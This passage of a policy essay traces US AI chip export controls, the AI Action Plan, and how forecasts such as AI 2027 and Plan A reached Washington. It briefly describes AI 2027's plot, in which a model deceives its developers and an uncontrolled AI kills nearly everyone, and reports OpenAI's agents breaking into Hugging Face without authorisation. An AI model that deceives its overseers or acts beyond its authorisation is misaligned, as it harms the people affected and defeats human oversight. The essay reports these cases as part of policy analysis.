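The Washington Examiner also wrote that the Trump administration had rescinded "the rule restricting chip exports". The administration had rescinded only a later measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which Biden's officials published five days before he left office.

The 2022 rules were about China, but the diffusion rule would have required licences to export advanced chips almost anywhere, with easy terms for 18 allies and limits on how much most other countries could buy. It would also have controlled the weights of the most powerful models, unless their developers had published them, using the same threshold of 10²⁶ operations as Biden's executive order. Chip companies and many foreign governments objected.

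On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the bureau announced in a press release that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it, as Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* reported. It did not formally remove most of the rule until November 2026. In the meantime, Senator Elizabeth Warren asked Congress's auditors whether the press release counted as a rule, according to the law firm Pillsbury.

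The China controls stayed in force throughout. In May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) reminded exporters that companies headquartered in China still needed licences, because that requirement predated the diffusion rule.

Trump did loosen the export controls in one respect. Since January 2026, officials have judged applications to sell chips such as Nvidia's H200 to China case by case, instead of presuming refusal. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) requires that an independent American laboratory test the chips, that sales not delay any American customer's order, and that the volume sent to China not exceed half of what the seller has shipped to American customers.

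In November 2026 the government tightened the controls again. Sellers now need a licence if they know their chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that provides large amounts of computing to Chinese companies. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold, equivalent to about 760 H200 chips. Data centres already above it have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because officials fear that buyers there will pass them on to China. American companies operating in those countries are exempt.

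Khan had pointed out in January 2021 that a Chinese firm could use this loophole to rent over the internet the chips it was not allowed to buy. Officials took almost six years to close it, so his paper does not explain why they acted in November. Dille (2026), in *Commerce Department moves to close AI chip loophole*, called the rule the first policy response to the scandal around Jensen Huang, who had resigned as Nvidia's chief executive that month and has since returned. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which normally writes export rules, only issued this one. Its *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury and the National Security Council wrote it.

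### Trump's AI Action Plan

On January 23, 2025, three days after cancelling Biden's AI order, Trump signed his own order on "American leadership" in AI. It led to the AI Action Plan of July 23, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The plan's three parts cover faster innovation, more data centres and power, and diplomacy and security. It calls for stricter enforcement of existing export controls on chips and for new controls on parts for chipmaking machines. A Democratic administration could have written much of the plan, and the House Science Committee notes that many of its proposals match those of the bipartisan House task force of December 2024.

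The White House science office led work on the plan under Michael Kratsios, who had held technology posts in Trump's first term and then worked for Scale AI, a company that sells data and services to AI developers and the Pentagon. Dean Ball, a former fellow at the Mercatus Center, a free-market think tank, describes himself as the plan's main staff drafter. More than 10,000 people and organisations sent comments. Some used the race to argue for policies that had little to do with national security. OpenAI, for example, warned that China could win if American companies lost the right to train models on copyrighted work.

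One of the plan's proposals probably did start in think tanks. It suggested using features in advanced chips to verify their location, so that officials can detect smuggling. CNAS had published a study of such features in January 2024. But by May 2025 Senator Tom Cotton had introduced a bill requiring location checks, so the idea could have reached the plan through Congress.

The America First Policy Institute is the think tank closest to the administration. Former Trump officials founded it in 2021, and its first chair, Linda McMahon, and first president, Brooke Rollins, both joined the cabinet in 2025. It does not have to name its donors, but Trump's political committee reported giving it $1 million in 2021. In July 2024 the *Washington Post* reported that Trump's allies had drafted an AI order that would launch military "Manhattan Projects". The institute said the document was not its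 official position. Its people clearly had access to the new government, but nobody who wrote the Action Plan has publicly credited the institute with any part of it.

### The institute's testimony on China

In April 2026 the institute's director of AI policy, Yusuf Mahmood, testified to the House committee on competition with China. In *China's Illicit Campaign to Steal and Subvert American AI Technology*, Mahmood (2026) said that China's best models are about seven months behind America's, a figure from the research group Epoch AI. Chinese organisations together own about a fifth as much AI computing power as Google.

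Mahmood argued that China steals because it cannot compete fairly on those terms. He focused on distillation, in which developers train a model on another model's answers. Anthropic has reported that about 24,000 fraudulent accounts generated over 16 million exchanges with its models, more than 13 million of them for one Chinese company, MiniMax. Mahmood also cited the January conviction of Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI trade secrets.

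These cases are well documented, but Mahmood drew too much from them. He wrote that the steady seven-month gap would be very unlikely without copying. But Chinese companies could also stay a steady number of months behind because they read the same published research, or because each new generation of chips reaches them late. Mahmood conceded that it is hard to estimate how much distillation speeds up Chinese AI.

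Helberg had seen a race to AGI, but Mahmood warned in his testimony of a rival that was behind, a "fast-following adversary" whose ambitions exceeded its abilities. He mentioned the commission's Manhattan Project proposal only as background to the possibility that China would nationalise its own AI industry.

Most of Mahmood's advice would suit people who worry about catastrophic risk. He asked Congress for security standards at AI companies, protection for whistleblowers, and $50 million to $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Biden's administration had opened the center in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In June 2025 Trump's commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it and told it to test foreign models as well as American ones. Mahmood wanted it to become the "first line of defense" against China's campaign.

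### Why the race outlasted a change of party

The China controls have lasted more than four years under both parties, whereas Biden's order on catastrophic risk lasted less than fifteen months. One reason is that the idea behind the controls was not tied to one party. Trump's first administration had already restricted Huawei, and Biden's officials built on that. In January 2023 the House voted 365 to 65 to create its committee on competition with China. The House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026) quotes its Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcoming the November rule as a way to "help protect America's lead in the AI race".

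The legal basis also matters, though less than it seems. A president can cancel an executive order with a signature, while the chip rules rest on a 2018 law and a licensing system that officials run every day. But the diffusion rule had the same legal basis, and Trump's officials abandoned it within four months. It burdened friendly countries and the American companies selling to them. The 2022 controls also cost American companies sales, but only in China, which both parties regard as a rival.

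The race framing also doesn't specify which policies to adopt. In January 2026 the Commerce Department justified selling H200 chips to China by the need to preserve American leadership in AI, and ten months later it cited America's position as global leader when it restricted China's access to chips in other countries. Sacks invoked the race to argue against safety testing, and Anthropic invoked national security to argue for export controls. People with opposite interests can accept the framing, so it rarely loses supporters when policy changes. The catastrophic-risk framing led more directly to duties for AI companies, which gave those companies and their allies a clear reason to oppose it.

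Some of the earlier concerns remained in the policy as part of the race with China. The Action Plan recommended research on keeping AI systems under human control and on making them withstand attacks by adversaries such as China. It also directed the renamed testing office to assess whether models could help with chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

### The case against the race, and the case for it

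In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that past industrial revolutions favoured countries that spread new technology through their whole economy, even when others had invented it. If AI follows that pattern, when a country builds the best model matters less than how many of its engineers and firms can use the technology. China's wide use of open models in its factories would then be a more serious challenge to the United States than any attempt to reach AGI first.

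Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who study the risks of technology at Cambridge, warned in 2018 that talk of an AI race could lead developers to neglect safety and make cooperation harder, even if no race was under way. Trump's decision to call off the signing in May 2026 is the kind of case they warned about, although it shortened the tests rather than preventing them.

Defenders of the race framing answer that China's government has said it wants to lead, and that China would be no less dangerous if Americans stopped calling it a rival. The doubters have also made mistakes. In September 2023, CSET's director told the Senate that large language models might matter less to competition with China than people thought, because the Communist Party would prefer AI it could control, such as surveillance systems (Murdick, 2023). By 2025, Chinese companies were releasing some of the most widely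 used language models in the world.

The best argument for the chip controls comes from Liang Wenfeng, the founder of the Chinese company DeepSeek, who said in 2024 that his firm's problem was bans on advanced chips and had never been money. The gap in computing power between the United States and China remains very large. In "What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap", Epoch AI (November 2026) estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7 per cent of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

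Critics of the controls can point to China's response. DeepSeek already runs a substantial share of one model's live traffic on Huawei's chips, according to TechNode's "DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips" (December 2026). Khan had expected that a ban on civilian sales would help Chinese chipmakers. But Huawei still makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, so the controls have so far deprived China of more computing power than its own industry has replaced.

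Chinese AI models are much closer to American ones than Chinese chips are. The models have trailed by an average of about seven months since 2023, and Mahmood reported the same pattern as recently as April 2026. On this measure, China has neither been about to overtake the United States, as the race framing often implies, nor fallen further behind since the 2022 controls, as their designers hoped. The gap might have closed without the controls, but nobody can test that, because no comparable country has had China's talent and money without the restrictions.

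How much a seven-month lead matters depends on what the new model can do. For most business uses it makes little difference, and a country that follows closely can save the cost of going first. For hacking it could matter a great deal, because companies could use the time to repair their software before others had a similar model. But the nearest rival to Mythos came from an American company, OpenAI, which caught up so quickly that the useful lead was shorter than the average gap with China.

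## How published AI scenarios reach officials

Jason Matheny and Ben Buchanan brought their ideas about AI into government by taking jobs there. Leopold Aschenbrenner and Daniel Kokotajlo, both former OpenAI employees, published theirs on public websites without a commission or government contract. Both predicted when superintelligence would arrive, and the vice president had read Kokotajlo's forecast within two months of its publication.

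### *Situational Awareness*

On June 4, 2024, Aschenbrenner published *Situational Awareness*, a book-length essay arguing that AGI was likely by 2027. He measured progress towards it in factors of ten. The computing power used to train the largest models was growing about threefold a year, and better algorithms were adding a similar gain each year. He also counted "unhobbling", his term for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving a chatbot tools. In the four years to 2023, these gains had taken OpenAI's models from writing barely coherent paragraphs to getting good marks in school exams. Aschenbrenner expected a similar jump by 2027, to models that could do an AI researcher's job. He expected companies to then run millions of copies to speed up AI research, and superintelligence to follow soon after.

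In his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner predicted that the US government would take over AGI development by 2027 or 2028, and urged AI companies to guard their secrets much more closely against China. He had just founded an investment firm focused on AGI, so he stood to gain if people believed him.

Ivanka Trump recommended Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" on social media in September 2024. Two months later, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed a program modeled on the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence, though its report gave no source for the idea.

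Kannegieter (2024), in *AI Timelines and National Security*, objected that Aschenbrenner's case for imminent AGI rested on assumptions that needed more scrutiny. *Situational Awareness: a two-year scorecard* (2026), an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, graded eight of Aschenbrenner's main predictions. Three were on track, two were open, two were too early to grade, and one was clearly wrong. The wrong one was that openly available models would fall behind. Their continued competitiveness weakens the advice about China, because protecting the leading companies' secrets achieves less if rivals can download models nearly as good.

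### How the authors built *AI 2027*

Kokotajlo's small non-profit, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2027* on April 3, 2025. Kokotajlo had some standing as a forecaster because much of his 2021 blog post predicting what AI would look like up to 2026 had come true. *Introducing AI 2027*, a post on Astral Codex Ten by his co-author Scott Alexander, also lists the misses. For example, Kokotajlo had expected American limits on chip exports to China in mid-2024, but they came in 2022.

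The authors wrote *AI 2027* one period at a time, asking at each point what would most likely happen next. When they reached an ending, they threw the draft away and started again. They ran about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players act as governments and companies, and took comments from more than 100 people. Scott Alexander then rewrote the text to make it more entertaining.

*AI 2027* bases its forecasts for 2025 and 2026 mostly on extending straight lines on graphs of computing power, algorithms and test scores. After that the method changes, because in the story AI starts to speed up AI research and the trend lines bend upwards. The scenario describes this later part as much less certain, with events in 2027 plausibly running five times faster or slower.

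The scenario follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. In early 2026 its AI speeds up its progress on algorithms by 50 per cent, and in January 2027 a new model, Agent-2, triples the pace. Chinese spies steal Agent-2 in February. By the end of 2027 AI is better than people at everything. The story splits when OpenBrain finds signs that its latest model is deceiving it. In one ending the company keeps racing because China is close behind, and the AI eventually kills nearly everyone. In the other it slows down, brings in outside researchers and builds an AI that obeys its makers, which leaves a small committee with enormous power.

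Eli Lifland, another co-author, explained on the podcast AXRP, in *50 - Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), that vague forecasts are more likely to be true, but specific ones give people something to examine. He also explained the choice of date, which was close to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing, meaning the year by which Kokotajlo thought the odds were even.

### What the vice president made of it

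The scenario spread quickly. A reader named Manuel reposted it on the Effective Altruism Forum, calling it the most well-researched scenario of its kind and asking sceptics for critiques. On May 15 the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat published an interview with Kokotajlo, *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (2025). Later that month he interviewed Vice President JD Vance, who said he had read the paper by "the guy that you had on" but had not heard the podcast. Rodriguez and Cox (2026) put the scenario's readership in the millions in their introduction to a later interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast.

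Douthat asked Vance whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control. Vance said he didn't know, partly because of the arms race. If America stopped, he asked, "does the People's Republic of China not take a pause?" He feared that Americans might end up "enslaved" to AI under Chinese control.

In online debates, some readers took this answer as proof that the scenario had backfired. Most of the plot concerns a contest with a Chinese company that includes spies and a theft, so an official with no background in AI safety could easily finish it more worried about China than about AI. Richard Ngo, another former OpenAI researcher, has told the authors that they strengthen a harmful story about a race, because nobody wins if the technology can't be controlled. Kokotajlo replied on Lawfare's *Scaling Laws* podcast that he had wanted to meet policymakers where they were,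 but that Ngo might be right.

Other readers were encouraged that Vance treated a pause as an open question. They pointed out that Washington had talked for a decade about beating China and normally ruled out a pause when asked.

Vance's earlier statements give a little support to readers who found the interview encouraging. In Paris that February he had said that nobody would win the future of AI by "hand-wringing about safety", and three months later he was willing to discuss losing control of it. But Douthat had asked him about it, and his worry about China was a common one, so he need not have got it from *AI 2027*. The administration's policy did not change either. Its AI Action Plan, published two months after the interview, was titled "Winning the Race".

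### "The Matrix" in a committee room

On June 25, 2025, the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on AI. Its senior Democrat, Raja Krishnamoorthi, showed a clip of a Chinese robot dog firing a machine gun, and then one from "The Matrix", in which the last humans fight an army of machines. According to the transcript, *Algorithms and Authoritarians* (2025), he told members that the machines were a form of AGI, that China was "making an all-out push to dominate AGI", and that the nightmare should be a wake-up call.

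The clip doesn't support that argument. The machines in the film have no country, and an AI that escaped its makers would be just as dangerous if those makers were American. Krishnamoorthi seemed to see this. He went on to say that nobody should release AI from either country until they know it is safe, and announced a bill to that effect, the AGI Safety Act. The clip gave a room of non-specialists the same picture in less than a minute, but no information about how likely that picture was, and it came straight after footage of a real weapon.

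He also displayed a report that OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, wanted to build a bunker before releasing AGI. Sutskever had made that remark in 2023 and had since left the company.

Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who now lobbies on AI, testified that America was in two separate races, one with China for commercial and military advantage and another towards superintelligence, which he described as "humanity against time". He wanted America to win the race with China, and for the race towards superintelligence he proposed secret government tests of whether people could lose control of AI, and a narrow dialogue with Beijing if the danger came close. Thomas Mahnken, who runs CSBA, the think tank that championed the revolution in military affairs, was more cautious than the politicians and said it was difficult, if not impossible, to predict how AI would develop.

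Transformer's *Washington is waking up to AGI* collected questions from members of Congress about AI escaping human control and found a level of awareness that would have been unthinkable months earlier. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz was less impressed, writing in *Congress Asks Better Questions* that most of the talk was orchestrated rhetoric about winning, though he also heard some excellent questions. The same speeches mixed the two, as Vance's answer had.

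### The date moves

Late in 2025 Kokotajlo wrote that things were going "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported a revised forecast of autonomous AI research in the early 2030s and superintelligence around 2034.

Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University and a persistent critic of such forecasts, was delighted. He reported in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Sriram Krishnan, a senior White House adviser on AI, was angry and felt he had been, in Marcus's words, "sold a bill of goods". Dawn reported that Krishnan left the White House in June 2026 without giving a reason.

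Krishnan's complaint is fair as far as the title of *AI 2027* goes, but there is a partial answer to it. Kokotajlo's median forecast had already slipped to 2028 by the day of publication, and Alexander subtitled his introduction "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". The title stayed the same, though, and few people who heard of *AI 2027* would have read the subtitle of a blog post about it. The complaint is also good evidence that the scenario had reached the White House staff, since an adviser who had ignored it would have had no reason to feel misled.

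In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median estimate for automated coding from late 2029 to mid-2028. Automated coding here means the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI ones. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved the group's dates slightly earlier again.

| When Kokotajlo gave it | His median for advanced AI |
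|---|---|
| When he began writing *AI 2027* | 2027 |
| April 2025, at publication | 2028 |
| Late 2025 | 2030 |
| August 2026 | About 2028 |

Marcus had announced that AGI was not coming in Trump's second term "and never was". The term runs until January 2029, so nobody can settle that yet, but Kokotajlo, who Marcus had said now shared his view, no longer agrees with him. Marcus also called the scenario "a work of fiction". It is fictional in form, but that doesn't settle whether its trend lines were sound. He also wrote that America had built its whole national policy on the idea of imminent AGI, but the core of that policy, the chip controls and the talk of a race, is years older than *AI 2027*.

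### Checking the predictions

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project checked the early part of its own scenario. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress had run at about 65 per cent of the predicted pace. That figure averages the predictions by category, because seven of the 15 were about computing power and would otherwise have dominated the result. Counting every prediction equally gives 75 per cent.

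The table adds later results. The last prediction comes from the authors' forecasting model, not from the story.

| Prediction | For | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| AI scores 85 per cent on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software bugs | Mid-2025 | 74.5 per cent |
| Leading company is worth $500 billion | June 2025 | OpenAI reached this in October |
| Leading company earns $18 billion a year | End of 2025 | OpenAI earned about $20 billion |
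| Leading company is 3 to 9 months ahead of its rivals | Late 2025 | 0 to 2 months |
| Best Chinese models are about 6 months behind | Mid-2026 | About 7 months |
| Stock market rises 30 per cent | 2026 | Nasdaq up about 4 per cent by December 4 |
| Leading company earns $55 billion a year | End of 2026 | OpenAI earned about $50 billion in late November |
| AI completes three-week tasks 80 per cent of the time | End of 2026 | Up to 27-hour tasks, half the time |

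The revenue figures are annual rates. The latest is from Fortune's "OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating" (December 2026), and the Nasdaq's close is from Xinhua's "U.S. stocks sink as AI sell-off deepens" (December 2026). Investors have been gloomier than the scenario predicted, while the companies' sales have nearly kept up with it.

The last row matters most because the forecast of automated research depends heavily on how long a task AI can finish. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published the measurement in "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure" (November 2026). METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need to finish it. Public models reached about an hour in March 2025 and now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. METR found that the figure is doubling about every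 3.6 months.

The predicted three working weeks, or 120 hours, is a little more than two doublings away, which is about eight months at METR's rate. The real shortfall is larger because the prediction was for an 80 per cent success rate and METR's figure is for 50 per cent, though companies may have stronger models that METR's public figures leave out. AI is behind the scenario on this measure, but a delay of a year or so is small compared with the error in the missile gap, when forecasters expected at least ten times as many missiles as the Soviets had.

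Other events happened earlier than in AI 2027. In that scenario, the fictional company OpenBrain first withholds a model from the public as too dangerous in January 2027, and the officials it briefs care most about hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic held back its Mythos model because of its hacking ability. That July, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, without authorisation. The scenario includes nothing like that in 2026.

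### What a date gains and costs

A specific date makes a forecast the concern of whoever will be in office at the time. An official can leave a forecast about "this century" to a successor, but AI 2027 described events within Vice President Vance's term. A date also lets critics hold forecasters to account, which led the AI 2027 team to publish a spreadsheet of their own errors within a year. Joseph Alsop's year-by-year table of Soviet missiles had the same appeal in 1958, but his readers had no way to count the missiles.

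Stories can also make events seem more likely than they are. In 1982 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked professional forecasters how likely it was that the United States and the Soviet Union would break off relations the following year. Another group judged the chance that the Soviets would invade Poland and that the two countries would then break off relations. The second group's estimate was more than three times as high, although two events together can't be more likely than one of them alone. The invasion gave a reason for the break, which made it easier to imagine. *AI 2027* links dozens of events in this way. Each can be a best guess even though the whole scenario is very unlikely to happen as written. Lifland described this trade-off, but most readers will not have kept it in mind.

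When one step in a scenario proves wrong, readers may dismiss the whole scenario. The AI Futures Project had never claimed that 2027 was certain, and in January 2026 it published a post to correct misunderstandings about how its dates had changed. By then newspapers had already reported that the apocalypse was postponed. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is typical. The forecast's later move back towards 2028 attracted much less notice, although it mattered more to an official deciding how fast to act.

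### *AI 2040: Plan A*

On July 9, 2026, the AI Futures Project published a second scenario, *AI 2040*, which its announcement called "a recommendation, not a prediction". In it, the American and Chinese governments agree to delay superintelligence until 2040, when it would otherwise have arrived in 2030. The group compared this with racing at full speed, slowing by a few months while keeping a lead over China, holding China back through sabotage or tighter export controls, and shutting down AI development.

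Kokotajlo calls the method "scenario scrutiny". Many plans sound sensible until somebody works out, year by year, what carrying them out would involve. He told Lawfare that the method exposed a flaw in his own plan. In the story, almost nothing important happens until the deal with China, but he now thinks American regulation would come first and make a deal easier. In August his colleagues published proposals for domestic rules.

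The deal depends on America and China each being able to catch the other cheating. All new AI chips would go to data centres with inspectors from both countries and some neutral ones. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* says that America could then be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at sites it could audit. Centres that only answer customers' questions would stay private, and engineers would limit the connections between their chips so that nobody could train a large model there efficiently. Research centres would have to publish everything they do. This would also let companies in other countries catch up, which is intended to prevent one company or one president from controlling the only superintelligence.

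Tom Davidson of Forethought, a research organisation, objected that the data centres built during the truce would leave both sides racing with far more computing power than before if the deal collapsed. Kokotajlo roughly guesses that ten times the computing power makes AI research three times faster, so a hundred times would make it about ten times faster. A step that takes a year today would then take about five weeks.

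He proposes giving both governments switches that destroy the new data centres. For those who doubt the switches, he suggests building America's centres in Mongolia and China's in Canada, where the other side could quickly seize them. He acknowledges that using the switches in peacetime would crash the economy, so they deter only if each government believes the other would accept that damage. The same question applied to Wohlstetter's bombers.

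Kokotajlo doesn't expect governments to agree to Plan A. He put its chance at 15 per cent, then raised it to 18 per cent after the Hugging Face break-in. He told Axios that a good plan was worth recommending even if its audience would probably ignore it. Semafor reported that people who want faster progress dismissed the plan as doom-mongering.

### Proposals to slow down

On July 28 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", that asked the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The letter came 19 days after Plan A and shared its aim, but the Hugging Face break-in earlier that month is enough to explain it. Kokotajlo welcomed the letter without claiming credit for it.

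In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a slowdown, and OpenAI's Sam Altman, Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis and Elon Musk backed him. In "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2" (November 2026), Amodei proposed a law to bring it about. Companies would have to assess risks, accept outside testing and let evaluators into their offices. The government could block dangerous training, and a company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause, and his delays would last months at each step, compared with ten years under Plan A. Axios reported in "AI leaders beg" (December 2026) that David Sacks, who had fought the testing order in May, called the plan "regulatory capture".

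Kokotajlo testified on September 30 at a Senate hearing on AI agents that attack computer systems, which Altman declined to attend. In *Senate Testimony Sept 2026*, Kokotajlo (2026) gave even odds that companies would automate AI research by the end of 2028. He made two requests, both much smaller than Plan A. He asked that investigators get far more access, because METR had been allowed only six days at OpenAI to examine one of several incidents. He also asked that companies cut the share of their computing power that goes to AI research from about half to about 10 per cent.

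*Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports that senators disagreed over whether slowing AI development would give China the lead. Vance had raised the same question sixteen months earlier. Plan A answers it by proposing inspectors and data centres that could be destroyed, but the plan needs China's consent, and no government has proposed such a deal.

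No plan to slow AI has become American policy. Solender (2026) reported in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were still pressing for a vote on their AI bill in mid-September. Bernie Sanders was planning a bill to ban superintelligence, according to Semafor. Of the bills now before Congress, the SAFE AI Act comes closest to the employees' request, but it is only a discussion draft.

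Companies have taken a few voluntary steps. Anthropic gave six METR staff nearly the same access as an employee in October, and OpenAI agreed in November to let four outside groups work inside the company. These steps partly meet Kokotajlo's first request. For the second, he suggested that outsiders could test any promise to slow down by checking whether the trend lines at Anthropic and OpenAI bend downwards. METR's November measurements, taken two months after Amodei's call, show no sign that they have.
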